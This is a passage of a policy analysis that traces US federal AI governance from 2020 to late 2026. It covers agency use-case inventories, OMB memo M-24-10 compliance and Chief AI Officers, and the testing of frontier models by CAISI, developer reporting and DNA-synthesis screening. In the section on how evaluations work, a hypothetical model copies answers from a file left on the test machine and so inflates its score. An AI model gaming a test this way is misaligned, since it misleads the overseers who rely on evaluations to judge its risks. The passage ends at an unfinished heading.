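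The inventories do better on repeated use, because the order required agencies to produce them every year. Auditors and journalists could compare one year's inventory with the next, and a reviewer for the Responsible AI Institute's *Federal Government AI Use Cases* built a database from the first set. Improvement was slow. Homeland Security sent GAO its 2023 inventory as proof that it had fixed the earlier problems, but GAO found that gaps remained.

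No agency is documented to have stopped a system because of its inventory. The Labor and Agriculture Departments and USAID told FedScoop that none of their uses conflicted with the order. The State Department mentioned "necessary adjustments or retirements" but named none. Agencies may have found nothing wrong, but several had never written the plans that were supposed to follow such a review.

The inventories clearly pass the survival test. Congress made them a statutory duty in December 2022, and the chief information officers' council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* provides a consolidated government-wide inventory for 2024. The 2020 order also required regular testing of AI but set no deadline, and neither the Stanford researchers nor GAO reported a testing programme that resulted from this requirement.

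## The 2023 order and agencies' own use of AI, 2023 to January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It was much broader than the 2019 and 2020 orders and included tasks on testing powerful models, reporting by their developers and screening purchases of synthetic DNA. But the duties that applied to the most agencies concerned the government's own use of AI.

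### More than a hundred deadlines

More than 50 federal bodies shared responsibility for the order's 150 requirements, 108 of which had a deadline, according to Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023). Nearly a fifth of the deadlines fell within 90 days and 94 percent within a year. Stanford HAI suggested that the deadlines may have been so short partly because agencies had already started many of the tasks.

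The White House also followed up more closely than it had on the earlier orders. Its new AI Council of senior officials met every four to six weeks, according to GAO. Stanford HAI's tracker (2024) lists five White House fact sheets on the order's progress between January and October 2024. The order also defined duties, responsible officials and reporting rules much more clearly than its predecessors had, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024).

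The order's weak points were staff and money. It devoted 21 requirements to recruiting and keeping AI staff, more than to any other subject. Stanford HAI read this as a sign that the government still lacked the experts it needed, including for the tasks in the order. An agency could owe a technical deliverable before it had hired anyone able to produce it. The order also could not supply money, and the Commerce Department's compliance plan later described AI governance as "broadly unfunded", according to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025). This white paper, a joint project of Stanford and the Administrative Conference, covers 266 agencies.

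### What M-24-10 required

The order gave OMB 150 days to tell agencies how to manage their AI. OMB did so on the 150th day, 28 March 2024, with *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known by its number, M-24-10. The memorandum was also based on two statutes, including the AI in Government Act, under which OMB's guidance to agencies had been overdue since 2021.

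| Date | Duty | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2024 | Name a Chief AI Officer | Every agency |
| 27 May 2024 | Convene an AI governance board | The 24 major agencies |
| 24 September 2024 | Publish a compliance plan, or state that the agency uses no AI and expects to use none | Every agency |
| Before 15 October 2024 | Ask OMB for any extension | Agencies with risky AI |
| 1 December 2024 | Apply the minimum practices to risky AI or stop using it | Agencies with risky AI |
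| 16 December 2024 | Send OMB the year's use-case inventory | Most agencies |
| 28 March 2025 | Publish a strategy for making better use of AI | The 24 major agencies |

The Chief AI Officer had to promote the use of AI as well as coordinate it and manage its risks. An agency could give the title to an official who already had another job, if that person had "significant expertise in AI". In the major agencies, the deputy secretary chaired a governance board and the officer served as vice-chair. The board had to meet at least twice a year.

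From 2024, agencies also had to mark which AI uses in their inventories were "safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting". A use qualified if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected, for example, people's safety, civil rights or access to public services. OMB listed uses it presumed to be risky, such as medical diagnosis, but an agency's Chief AI Officer could take a system off the list after a documented risk assessment.

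Agencies had to follow the minimum practices for risky uses of AI. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment weighing its benefits against its risks, test it in conditions close to real use, and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. Afterwards the agency had to monitor the system, train its operators, and review and retest it at least once a year. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to look for differences in performance between demographic groups and consult the people affected.

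Suppose a government hospital already uses AI to flag scans that may show a tumour. By 1 December the hospital must assess the system, test it and get the results reviewed. If the vendor won't share the model, staff can run scans through the service and check its answers. If the tests can't be ready in time, the agency can ask OMB for up to one more year, explaining how patients will be protected in the meantime. The agency's Chief AI Officer can also waive a required practice if following it would make patients less safe overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Without an extension or a waiver, the hospital must stop using the system until it complies.

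This default made M-24-10 much stricter than the 2020 order, which had told agencies only to "strive" to fix faulty AI. The default worked like a hammer provision, because an agency that did nothing lost the use of its system. But the agency itself decided whether a system was risky and whether its tests were good enough, and the official who could grant waivers was also responsible for promoting AI.

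### All of it done, or about half

The White House announced in January 2024 that every 90-day task was done, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024). Outside researchers at Stanford HAI could confirm only 11 of the 21 tasks at the time. They found progress on eight others and no independent evidence for the remaining two.

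Some of the eight counted as "in progress" only because they had no natural end. For example, the State Department had started a pilot programme for renewing visas inside the United States, but the order also required it to keep enough appointments available for AI experts. Agencies had good reason to keep other work secret, such as their assessments of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure. It is less clear why outsiders could find information about a new Department of Transportation working group only in the White House's fact sheet.

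At least one 90-day task was late. The order gave GSA until January 2024 to issue a framework for prioritizing AI products for security approval, but GSA issued the final version on 27 June 2024. The White House may have counted a draft as completing the task. GAO rated the task "fully implemented" in its September 2024 audit because the rating depended on whether an agency had done the work, regardless of when.

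GAO gave that rating to all 13 requirements it reviewed. It chose them from more than 100 because they were due by the end of March, concerned AI management and staffing across the government, and had clear deliverables. All 13 belonged to White House offices and central agencies such as OMB and OPM, so the audit didn't cover what ordinary agencies had to do afterwards.

Some of the 13 were also very easy to meet. One was to establish the White House AI Council, which the order did on the day it was signed. Two others only told officials to "consider" something. A board that funds technology projects had to consider giving AI projects priority, and GSA officials told GAO that the board had done so verbally at two meetings. GAO accepted instructions from early 2023, months before the order, and a draft update as meeting the requirement to issue inventory instructions. OMB finished the update,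 *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), in August.

Results varied more once the work passed to individual agencies. *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, reported that only about half of agencies had met the September deadline for compliance plans. A footnote lists 31 of 50 agencies, or 62 percent, as having published plans. The lower figure may be the count on the day of the deadline, because several agencies published late. The 31 included 23 of the 24 major agencies. If the missing one was also among the 50, only eight of the other 26 agencies had published a plan that EPIC could find.

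Wang and colleagues checked again on 20 October, counting either a full plan or a statement that the agency used no AI. In their figures, the result depends heavily on which agencies are counted and when.

| Agencies counted | Published by 24 September | Published by 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| 24 major agencies | 19 (79%) | 24 (100%) |
| Those 24 and 11 large independent agencies | 22 (63%) | 30 (86%) |
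| 86 agencies, counting most departments and their bureaus as one | Not reported | 55 (64%) |

These percentages all describe the same set of documents. The major agencies all published within a few weeks of the deadline, so counting only them and ignoring a short delay gives 100 percent. Of the 35 largest agencies, 63 percent published on time. Many of the 266 agencies are bureaus that relied on their department's plan, so it would be unfair to divide the 55 documents by all 266, which would give just 21 percent.

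The major agencies matter most for AI safety. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) shows that they accounted for 349 of the 351 publicly reported uses that could affect safety or rights. A missing plan at a small agency therefore matters much less than a poor plan at Veterans Affairs.

Agencies had become better at publishing. Wang and colleagues compare the 86 percent in 2024 with the 12 percent of agencies that had published plans for regulating AI under the 2019 order. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the 12 percent comes from a group that included many small regulators, while the 86 percent covers only large agencies. Even the 64 percent for the broadest group is about five times the earlier figure.

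### What the plans contained

Many of the plans were vague. The Securities and Exchange Commission answered a question about barriers to responsible AI by promising a working group to identify them. The Department of Energy explained how it would apply the minimum practices by saying that a working group would help implement them and that the department would confirm it had done so. Tobin-Miyaji found no concrete steps in the department's explanation and no indication of what would happen if a system fell short.

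The article also criticised plans for not mentioning the systems that agencies actually used. The Social Security Administration's compliance plan, for example, didn't mention Insight, a tool that checks disability decisions for possible errors. In a survey by the agency's inspector general, 20 percent of staff who used Insight reported problems with the accuracy of its warnings. The criticism is only partly fair, because under M-24-10 agencies were to list individual systems in their inventories, which were due later. In the January 2025 inventory, the agency marked 9 of its 23 uses as risky, but the total doesn't show whether Insight was one of them.

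Wang and colleagues reconstructed OMB's template for the plans, turned it into 58 questions, and scored the 42 full plans they had found. Plans scored well on questions about whether something existed and much worse on questions about how it would work. Thirty-seven plans identified a governance body, but only 14 described how that body would achieve its aims. Twenty-five agencies had written guidance on generative AI, 14 reported safeguards for it, and nine described how they put the safeguards in place.

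An agency with good practices could still submit a plan with little detail, because M-24-10 did not require an answer to every question in the template. A few plans did describe rules that affect daily work. The State Department required a person to review all generative AI output, and the Social Security Administration had blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services. These rules are better evidence of oversight than the existence of a board, although the agencies may have adopted them before OMB asked for a plan.

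### Officers with other jobs

By October 2024, all 24 major agencies and 9 of the 11 large independent ones had publicly named a Chief AI Officer. Wang and colleagues found names for only 80 of the 266 agencies overall. The true number of agencies with an officer is probably higher, because agencies had to report their officers to OMB but not to the public, and it was unclear whether a bureau inside a department needed its own officer.

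Of the 80 officers, 71 (89 percent) already had another senior job. The most common was chief information officer, who runs an agency's computer systems. Only the Justice Department appointed someone from outside government, a computer science professor. Just over half of the officers had identifiable experience in technology outside government, and fewer had worked on AI. One officer told the researchers that even the council of Chief AI Officers knew too little about AI.

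Officers defended the double appointments as practical because the deadline was short, money was tight, and an insider already knew the agency's systems. In a small agency there might not be enough work for a full-time officer. But some officers in larger agencies saw advantages in a dedicated post, since questions from Congress, auditors and journalists took up much of their time. The gains that Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found in private firms followed the appointment of full-time staff, so they are little evidence that an official who adds AI to a full-time job would achieve the same.

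The double role also makes independent review harder. A chief information officer's department often builds or buys the agency's software, and as Chief AI Officer, the same person could review a risky system or exempt it from a test. M-24-10 barred anyone directly involved in developing a system from reviewing it, but a senior official who took no direct part in the development can still want the project to succeed.

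Agencies asked for little money to support these officers. In their budget requests for fiscal year 2025, 94 of the 266 agencies mentioned AI activities, and 60 gave AI its own line. Only 15 of the 24 major agencies explicitly requested money for the Chief AI Officer. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose work goes far beyond compliance. Elsewhere, requests to support the officer averaged $270,000, which might pay for one or two experienced employees. Twenty agencies asked for supporting staff, and none outside Defense asked for more than nine.

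These figures may understate the effort, because agencies could pay for the work from their general technology budgets. Many agencies had probably also drafted their requests before M-24-10 was final, although OMB had published a draft in late 2023. The figures may also overstate the effort, because Congress could give an agency less than it requested.

Wang and colleagues warned that the heavy focus on compliance and the short reporting deadlines risked "fueling a culture of compliance theater". They worried that officers would neglect the rest of their job, including finding good uses for AI. Their warning draws on anonymous interviews with officers who may not be typical, and they did not measure whether M-24-10 made any system safer. It is still plausible, because an official with two jobs and a reporting deadline will probably write the report before designing a better test.

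### Risky systems after 1 December

The inventories became much longer and more informative in 2024. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) reported that 37 agencies disclosed 1,757 uses, compared with 710 the year before. Agencies marked 227 of the 2024 uses as affecting safety or rights. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (March 2025) called the 2024 inventories "a major leap in government transparency". Part of the increase must come from fuller reporting, since agencies had left many systems out of earlier lists.

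The December total left out the Justice Department, which has some of the most sensitive systems. By 23 January 2025, OMB had raised the number of risky uses by 124 to 351, and 124 is exactly the number listed for Justice. Those uses can't have been in the December figures, because Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) put Homeland Security second to Veterans Affairs in those figures, and Homeland Security had only 34 risky uses even in January.

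The agencies also differed enormously in how many of their uses they marked as risky.

| Agency | Uses reported | Marked as risky |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 (63%) |
| Justice | 240 | 124 (52%) |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 (19%) |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 (1%) |
| Interior | 180 | 0 |
| Transportation | 66 | 0 |

Much of this variation is reasonable, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and Justice investigates crimes, while the Interior Department mostly manages land and wildlife. But labelling a system risky brought extra work and a deadline, so an agency had a motive to decide that its AI was not a principal basis for any important decision. A low count may reflect harmless systems or lenient labelling, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

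Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* (2025) that by 16 December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the risky uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses let people appeal the system's result or opt for a human instead.

This is the best evidence that M-24-10 made agencies do more than write plans. If the percentages refer to the 227 uses in the December list, which fits the rest of the article, agencies had assessed more than 180 systems individually. On that reading, the percentages leave out the Justice Department's 124 uses. The overall share assessed would be only a little above half if Justice had assessed none of them, and near 90 percent if it had assessed them all.

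For an "independent evaluation" under M-24-10, an office inside the agency reviewed documents, including the impact assessment and existing test results. The evaluation did not have to include new testing. Real-world testing is a closer measure of agencies' capacity to evaluate AI, but Martorana gave no separate figure for it.

The remaining systems may still have been within the rules. The inventories include uses that were still in development or already retired, and the practices applied only to AI in use. Martorana also wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases". A news summary, *Federal AI Use Cases Double in 2024, New Report Shows*, put the number at 206. If each extension covered a different one of the 227 risky uses, about nine in ten had not met every practice by the deadline, but it is unclear whether each did. Even that share would be compatible with Martorana's figure,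 because a system with a finished impact assessment might need an extension for one missing practice, such as consulting the people affected.

An extension had some substance, since the agency had to justify it, describe temporary safeguards and plan how to comply within a year. But if OMB granted more than 200 extensions, the rule that agencies must comply or stop did not force many systems to stop that December. It may have worked more as a schedule for gradual improvement. That could be sensible for a hospital AI system that does more good than harm, as long as the agency completes the missing tests during the extra year.

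Martorana's article doesn't give the number of systems that agencies stopped, altered or exempted by waiver. M-24-10 required each agency to publish summaries of its waivers and of its decisions to remove systems from the risky group, so a full count would have to start with those summaries. A list of retired systems wouldn't be enough to show the memo's effect, because agencies also drop software when a contract ends or a better product appears. Agencies may have improved some systems while assessing them, which a percentage of completed assessments would not show.

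### The talent surge

The order's hiring campaign, which the White House called the AI talent surge, targeted the shortage of experts. OPM allowed agencies to use faster hiring procedures for four kinds of technical job until the end of 2028. Specialists from nine agencies worked out together how to assess data scientists, so that several agencies could hire from one job advertisement. By February 2024, a new recruitment website had directed about 2,300 applications to federal technology programmes.

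OMB told GAO that agencies had hired more than 150 people by the spring of 2024 and expected to hire another 94 by the summer. This was a real gain in resources within months of the order, but a small one, since 150 people is only about six for each of the government's 24 major agencies. The surge also recruited software engineers, product managers, lawyers and recruiters. They may all have been useful, but few would be able to test an AI model.

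Tobin-Miyaji pointed out that the Department of Transportation's plan discussed hiring staff to develop and introduce AI, but not to evaluate it. Wang and colleagues examined 42 plans, of which five mentioned setting up a dedicated AI team and seven mentioned expanding one.

Whether the surge built lasting capacity depends on who stayed after the change of president, and GAO's figures stop before then. Some new staff may never have expected to stay long, because OPM also authorised temporary appointments. The faster hiring procedures could outlast the order, but OPM was free to end them early, and they help only agencies that want to hire and have money for salaries.

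### The five tests

The order was better resourced than its predecessors but still not well resourced. It brought in at least 150 people, and some agencies requested money for their officers, but most of those officers also had another job, and the typical request would have paid for a very small team. Agencies could also apply to a central technology fund, but only six had submitted AI proposals by June 2024.

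M-24-10 improved access to the systems that agencies used. Agencies had developed about half of the reported uses in-house, according to Martorana, which should make those systems easier to examine. Under M-24-10, agencies were to test a purchased product from outside if the vendor would not share the model. But officers told Wang and colleagues that they had trouble getting isolated test environments, evaluation methods and sound data.

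Agencies clearly repeated the inventories, producing more detailed ones in 2024. It's less clear whether they repeated the tests. M-24-10 required agencies to retest each risky system at least once a year, so for many systems the second round would not have been due until late 2025. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and OMB later replaced M-24-10.

M-24-10 gave agencies a stronger instruction to stop using unsafe AI than any earlier mandate had. The completed assessments show that agencies took at least part of it seriously, but the government-wide figures don't connect those assessments to any system that an agency stopped or changed. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the memo built oversight capacity.

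The revocation came less than two months after the minimum practices took effect, and it tested which requirements would survive. The inventories were the best protected, because Congress had required them by law in 2022. Compliance plans had some protection, since M-24-10 tied them to the AI in Government Act and made them due every two years until 2036. The minimum practices and the Chief AI Officers depended much more on what the next president's budget office chose to keep.

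## Model testing, developer reporting and DNA-synthesis screening: three tasks of the 2023 order followed to 2026

Executive Order 14110 also dealt with dangers that arise outside the government. It required agencies to develop ways of testing powerful AI models, to make the developers of those models report to the government, and to get suppliers of synthetic DNA to check for orders that could be used to build a dangerous virus. The first deadlines for these tasks fell 90 to 270 days after the order, and agencies delivered something within days of each one. By December 2026 the reporting requirement had disappeared, but the government had a small centre that had tested dozens of models and a strict new DNA policy that was not yet fully in force.

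| | Model testing | Developer reporting | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Guidelines and benchmarks for testing | Company reports on large models and computing clusters | A framework to encourage suppliers to screen orders |
| In charge | NIST | Commerce Department | White House science office (OSTP) |
| First deadline | 26 July 2024 | 28 January 2024 | 27 April 2024 |
| Delivered | Guidelines on 26 July, some only in draft | First demands for reports in January | Framework on 29 April |
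| Legal basis | NIST's research powers and voluntary agreements | Defense Production Act | Conditions on federal research grants |
| Money in the order | None | None | None |

The same president assigned all three tasks on the same day and provided no money for any of them, so those factors can't explain why the results differ. The comparison is still not a true experiment, because the tasks affected different industries and had different legal bases.

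### An institute without a deadline

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan its own tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological and other threats. None of these tasks required a new testing body.

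The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 at Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). That decision, which produced the team that still tests models today, was separate from the order. The order's 270-day deadline applied to documents, which NIST published on the last day. Journalists often credit the order with founding the institute, as in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The order probably did help by giving the work presidential backing and a list of technical tasks that somebody had to do.

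In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the institute access to their models before and after release. Two months later, Biden signed a national security memorandum that the 2023 order had called for. It made the institute the government's main contact with AI companies on testing and gave it 180 days to seek voluntary pre-deployment evaluations of at least two frontier models. The tests were to cover abilities such as hacking and helping to develop biological or chemical weapons.

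This deadline was unusual because it called for tests rather than a plan. The institute was well placed to meet it because it already had agreements with two leading developers. It had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Biden signed the memorandum. By the end of the year it had published results for that model and for OpenAI's o1, both tested jointly with its British counterpart.

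The institute outlasted the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers. Axios had reported that the institute would probably switch from AI safety to speeding up AI development. CAISI gave more attention to national security and foreign competitors, but it kept testing models. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

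That same month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements were continuing under updated terms. CAISI therefore had access to models from five major American developers, more than it had under President Biden, whose administration founded it.

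### What an evaluation involves

Testers first choose an ability to measure, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and write tasks whose results they can check. The developer then supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST explained when it announced the new agreements. A model that normally refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and testers want to know what would happen if somebody got around the refusal.

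Testers have to run the tasks more than once, trying different set-ups to find out what a model can do at its best. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the government to spend more on CAISI, points out that a model's score increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Testers also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see how it reached its answers.

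Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking puzzles and solves 30 with basic tools and 55 with better ones. When the testers read its work, they find that it copied six of the 55 answers from a file left on the test computer, and that four of the 45 puzzles it failed had no solution. If they drop the unsolvable puzzles and count the copied answers as failures, the model solved 49 of 96, or 51 percent. A team that had time only for the first run would have reported 30 percent and made the model look much safer than it was.

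Some of this work requires knowledge that only the government has, such as classified information about weapons. The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. IFP expects that a set of tests could run for many years before it needs major changes, which seems optimistic given how quickly models improve.

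### Three directors, two names and fewer publications

CAISI's leadership was much less stable than its testing. In April 2026 the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, then reportedly pushed him out after four days. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over its refusal to allow the military unrestricted use of its technology. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

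In June, newspapers reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. A week earlier, a new executive order had called for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, with a central role for the National Security Agency. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI continue publishing where possible, because AI companies and outside researchers learn from its results (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

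The restriction may not have been complete at first. CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so at least one new result appeared after the first reports. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November. Secrecy can be sensible when a result would show attackers which model to use, but it also deprives outsiders of the best evidence that the testing continues and is done well.

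The White House has also taken more direct control of the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money, as some think, but it could also let political appointees alter or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry, as critics fear.

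By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed a government-wide switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The centre's work doesn't seem to have changed with its name. Its duties still include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and assessments of foreign models (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

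### What the money can pay for

The centre has never had much money. IFP estimated in 2026 that the centre had about $15 million for the year. Congress had provided up to $10 million, and the rest was that year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

| Annual amount | Source |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, fiscal year 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, with the loan |
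| $20 million | Proposed in a House bill, June 2026 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal centre |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal year 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the centre's duties |

IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $15 million would pay for at most 43 people, and fewer once the centre had bought computing time and hired contractors. The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so without an increase from Congress the centre would have less to spend in 2027. In November 2026, more than a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still put the centre's funding at $10 million.

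The largest item in the $84 million estimate is $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards. Another $13.7 million would pay for monitoring AI progress and running the tests. IFP based its figures on conversations with testing organisations and on staffing at similar bodies. Those organisations may favour generous budgets, but the administration's request for 2027 was almost the same as IFP's minimum. The administration prepared that request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how much better models had become at hacking.

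A statute could make the centre more secure. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a testing centre at NIST, authorise $20 million a year for it, and let it hire up to 15 experts at above-normal pay. But Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and the law would expire after five years. The centre would have no regulatory power, and no government could use information a company gave the centre to regulate that company's related activities. The bill would therefore protect evaluation capacity but leave oversight capacity weak.

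### Reporting on large models

The 2023 order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Each company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how it protected them from theft, and the results of its red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' location and computing power.

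Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological data. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. The general and cluster thresholds fit together:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, the same training would take about 29 days, so the order covered roughly the clusters that could train a reportable model within a month.

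The order required companies to report any tests they ran, but it didn't require them to run any. The reports could have given the government early warning of a powerful new model, but the order didn't identify any decision that officials would base on them.

Unlike the testing agreements, the reporting duty was compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had used those powers to make developers report. This met the 90-day deadline but was temporary. A lasting duty needed a regulation, and the order set no date for one.

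Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order four months later, which is unsurprising because final rules usually take longer than that. If Commerce had started soon after the order and finished in time, the new administration would have had to go through rulemaking to repeal the reporting requirement.

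Since then the federal government has relied more on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Two months later, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies make DNA to order for biology laboratories. To screen an order, a supplier compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is legitimate. Screening is much older than the 2023 executive order. Scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and private organisations had developed screening software for voluntary use by the middle of that decade (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

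The order gave OSTP 180 days to write a framework that would encourage suppliers to screen. The deadline fell on a Saturday, and OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came out the following Monday. Agencies that fund research then had another 180 days to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier's own attestation was enough to show that it did. The Department of Homeland Security was supposed to develop ways to stress-test the screening and report on the results every year.

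In May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, researchers could read on a government page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that agencies would change the rules, but the page did not describe the new ones.

The White House issued a considerably stricter replacement on 5 November 2026. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, says that NIST will set standards and verify the screening services itself, so the government will no longer rely mainly on suppliers' word. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear threats, describes the main duties.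 Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines that make DNA must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

A grant recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to watch what their laboratories buy. The policy will take full effect in October 2027.

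The policy also has substantial gaps. 王 (2026) reported the views of several American experts in a Chinese news article, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that the policy exempts short sequences and buyers without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned about the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages manufacturers to replace them or buy them back but doesn't require them to.

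Officials delivered a framework based on self-attestation almost exactly on time, and a policy with government checks and penalties 15 months late. Whether a document met its deadline is therefore a poor guide to its content. The delay did not necessarily improve the policy, since the two documents came from different administrations and the second could build on the first. The stricter policy has also not yet been shown to work. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", so there could still be verification standards but too few people to apply them.

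### Why the results differed

Testing had a permanent home at NIST, which has laboratories, experienced staff and a long history of working with industry, and which could keep the institute going under a new name. A stable host isn't enough to explain why testing survived, because reporting had one in the same department. The difference within Commerce was that testing had its own unit with its own staff and budget, while reporting was a task for an existing bureau.

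Which agency runs the work may matter more for DNA screening. OSTP is a small White House office whose leaders change with the president, and the framework stalled there after the change of president in 2025. The new policy assigns the continuing work to NIST and the health department. NIST was already running a programme on the subject, which its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes.

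Companies also had more to gain from testing than from reporting. Developers that let CAISI test their models get free advice from experts who may know about classified threats, while reporting training plans creates paperwork and a risk that secrets will leak. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Support for DNA screening is broader still. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The request was easy for the AI companies to make because others would pay most of the cost. The manufacturers had a commercial reason, since suppliers that screen have to compete with those that don't.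 *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the policy's momentum to industry support, national security concerns in both parties, and several biosecurity incidents. It also identifies a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

The new administration had its own uses for model testing. It wanted to compare American models with Chinese ones and warn businesses about security flaws in the Chinese models, and CAISI could do both. The reports on training runs had no comparable user, so an official who wanted to abolish them would not have had to justify ending a product that other officials regularly received.

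New dangers helped testing, but they can't explain why compulsory reporting wasn't revived too. After the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the White House hurriedly formed a task force, according to IFP, and the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks later. CAISI signed its three new agreements soon afterwards, although the negotiations may have begun earlier. The same dangers were also a good reason to revive compulsory reporting, which would have told officials in advance what was coming. The growing concern about security also seems to have led to the restrictions on what CAISI could publish.

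Three cases are too few to rank these explanations with confidence. The most plausible account is that testing and screening survived because influential people outside the responsible office wanted the results, while reporting depended almost entirely on the order that required it.

### Britain's institute

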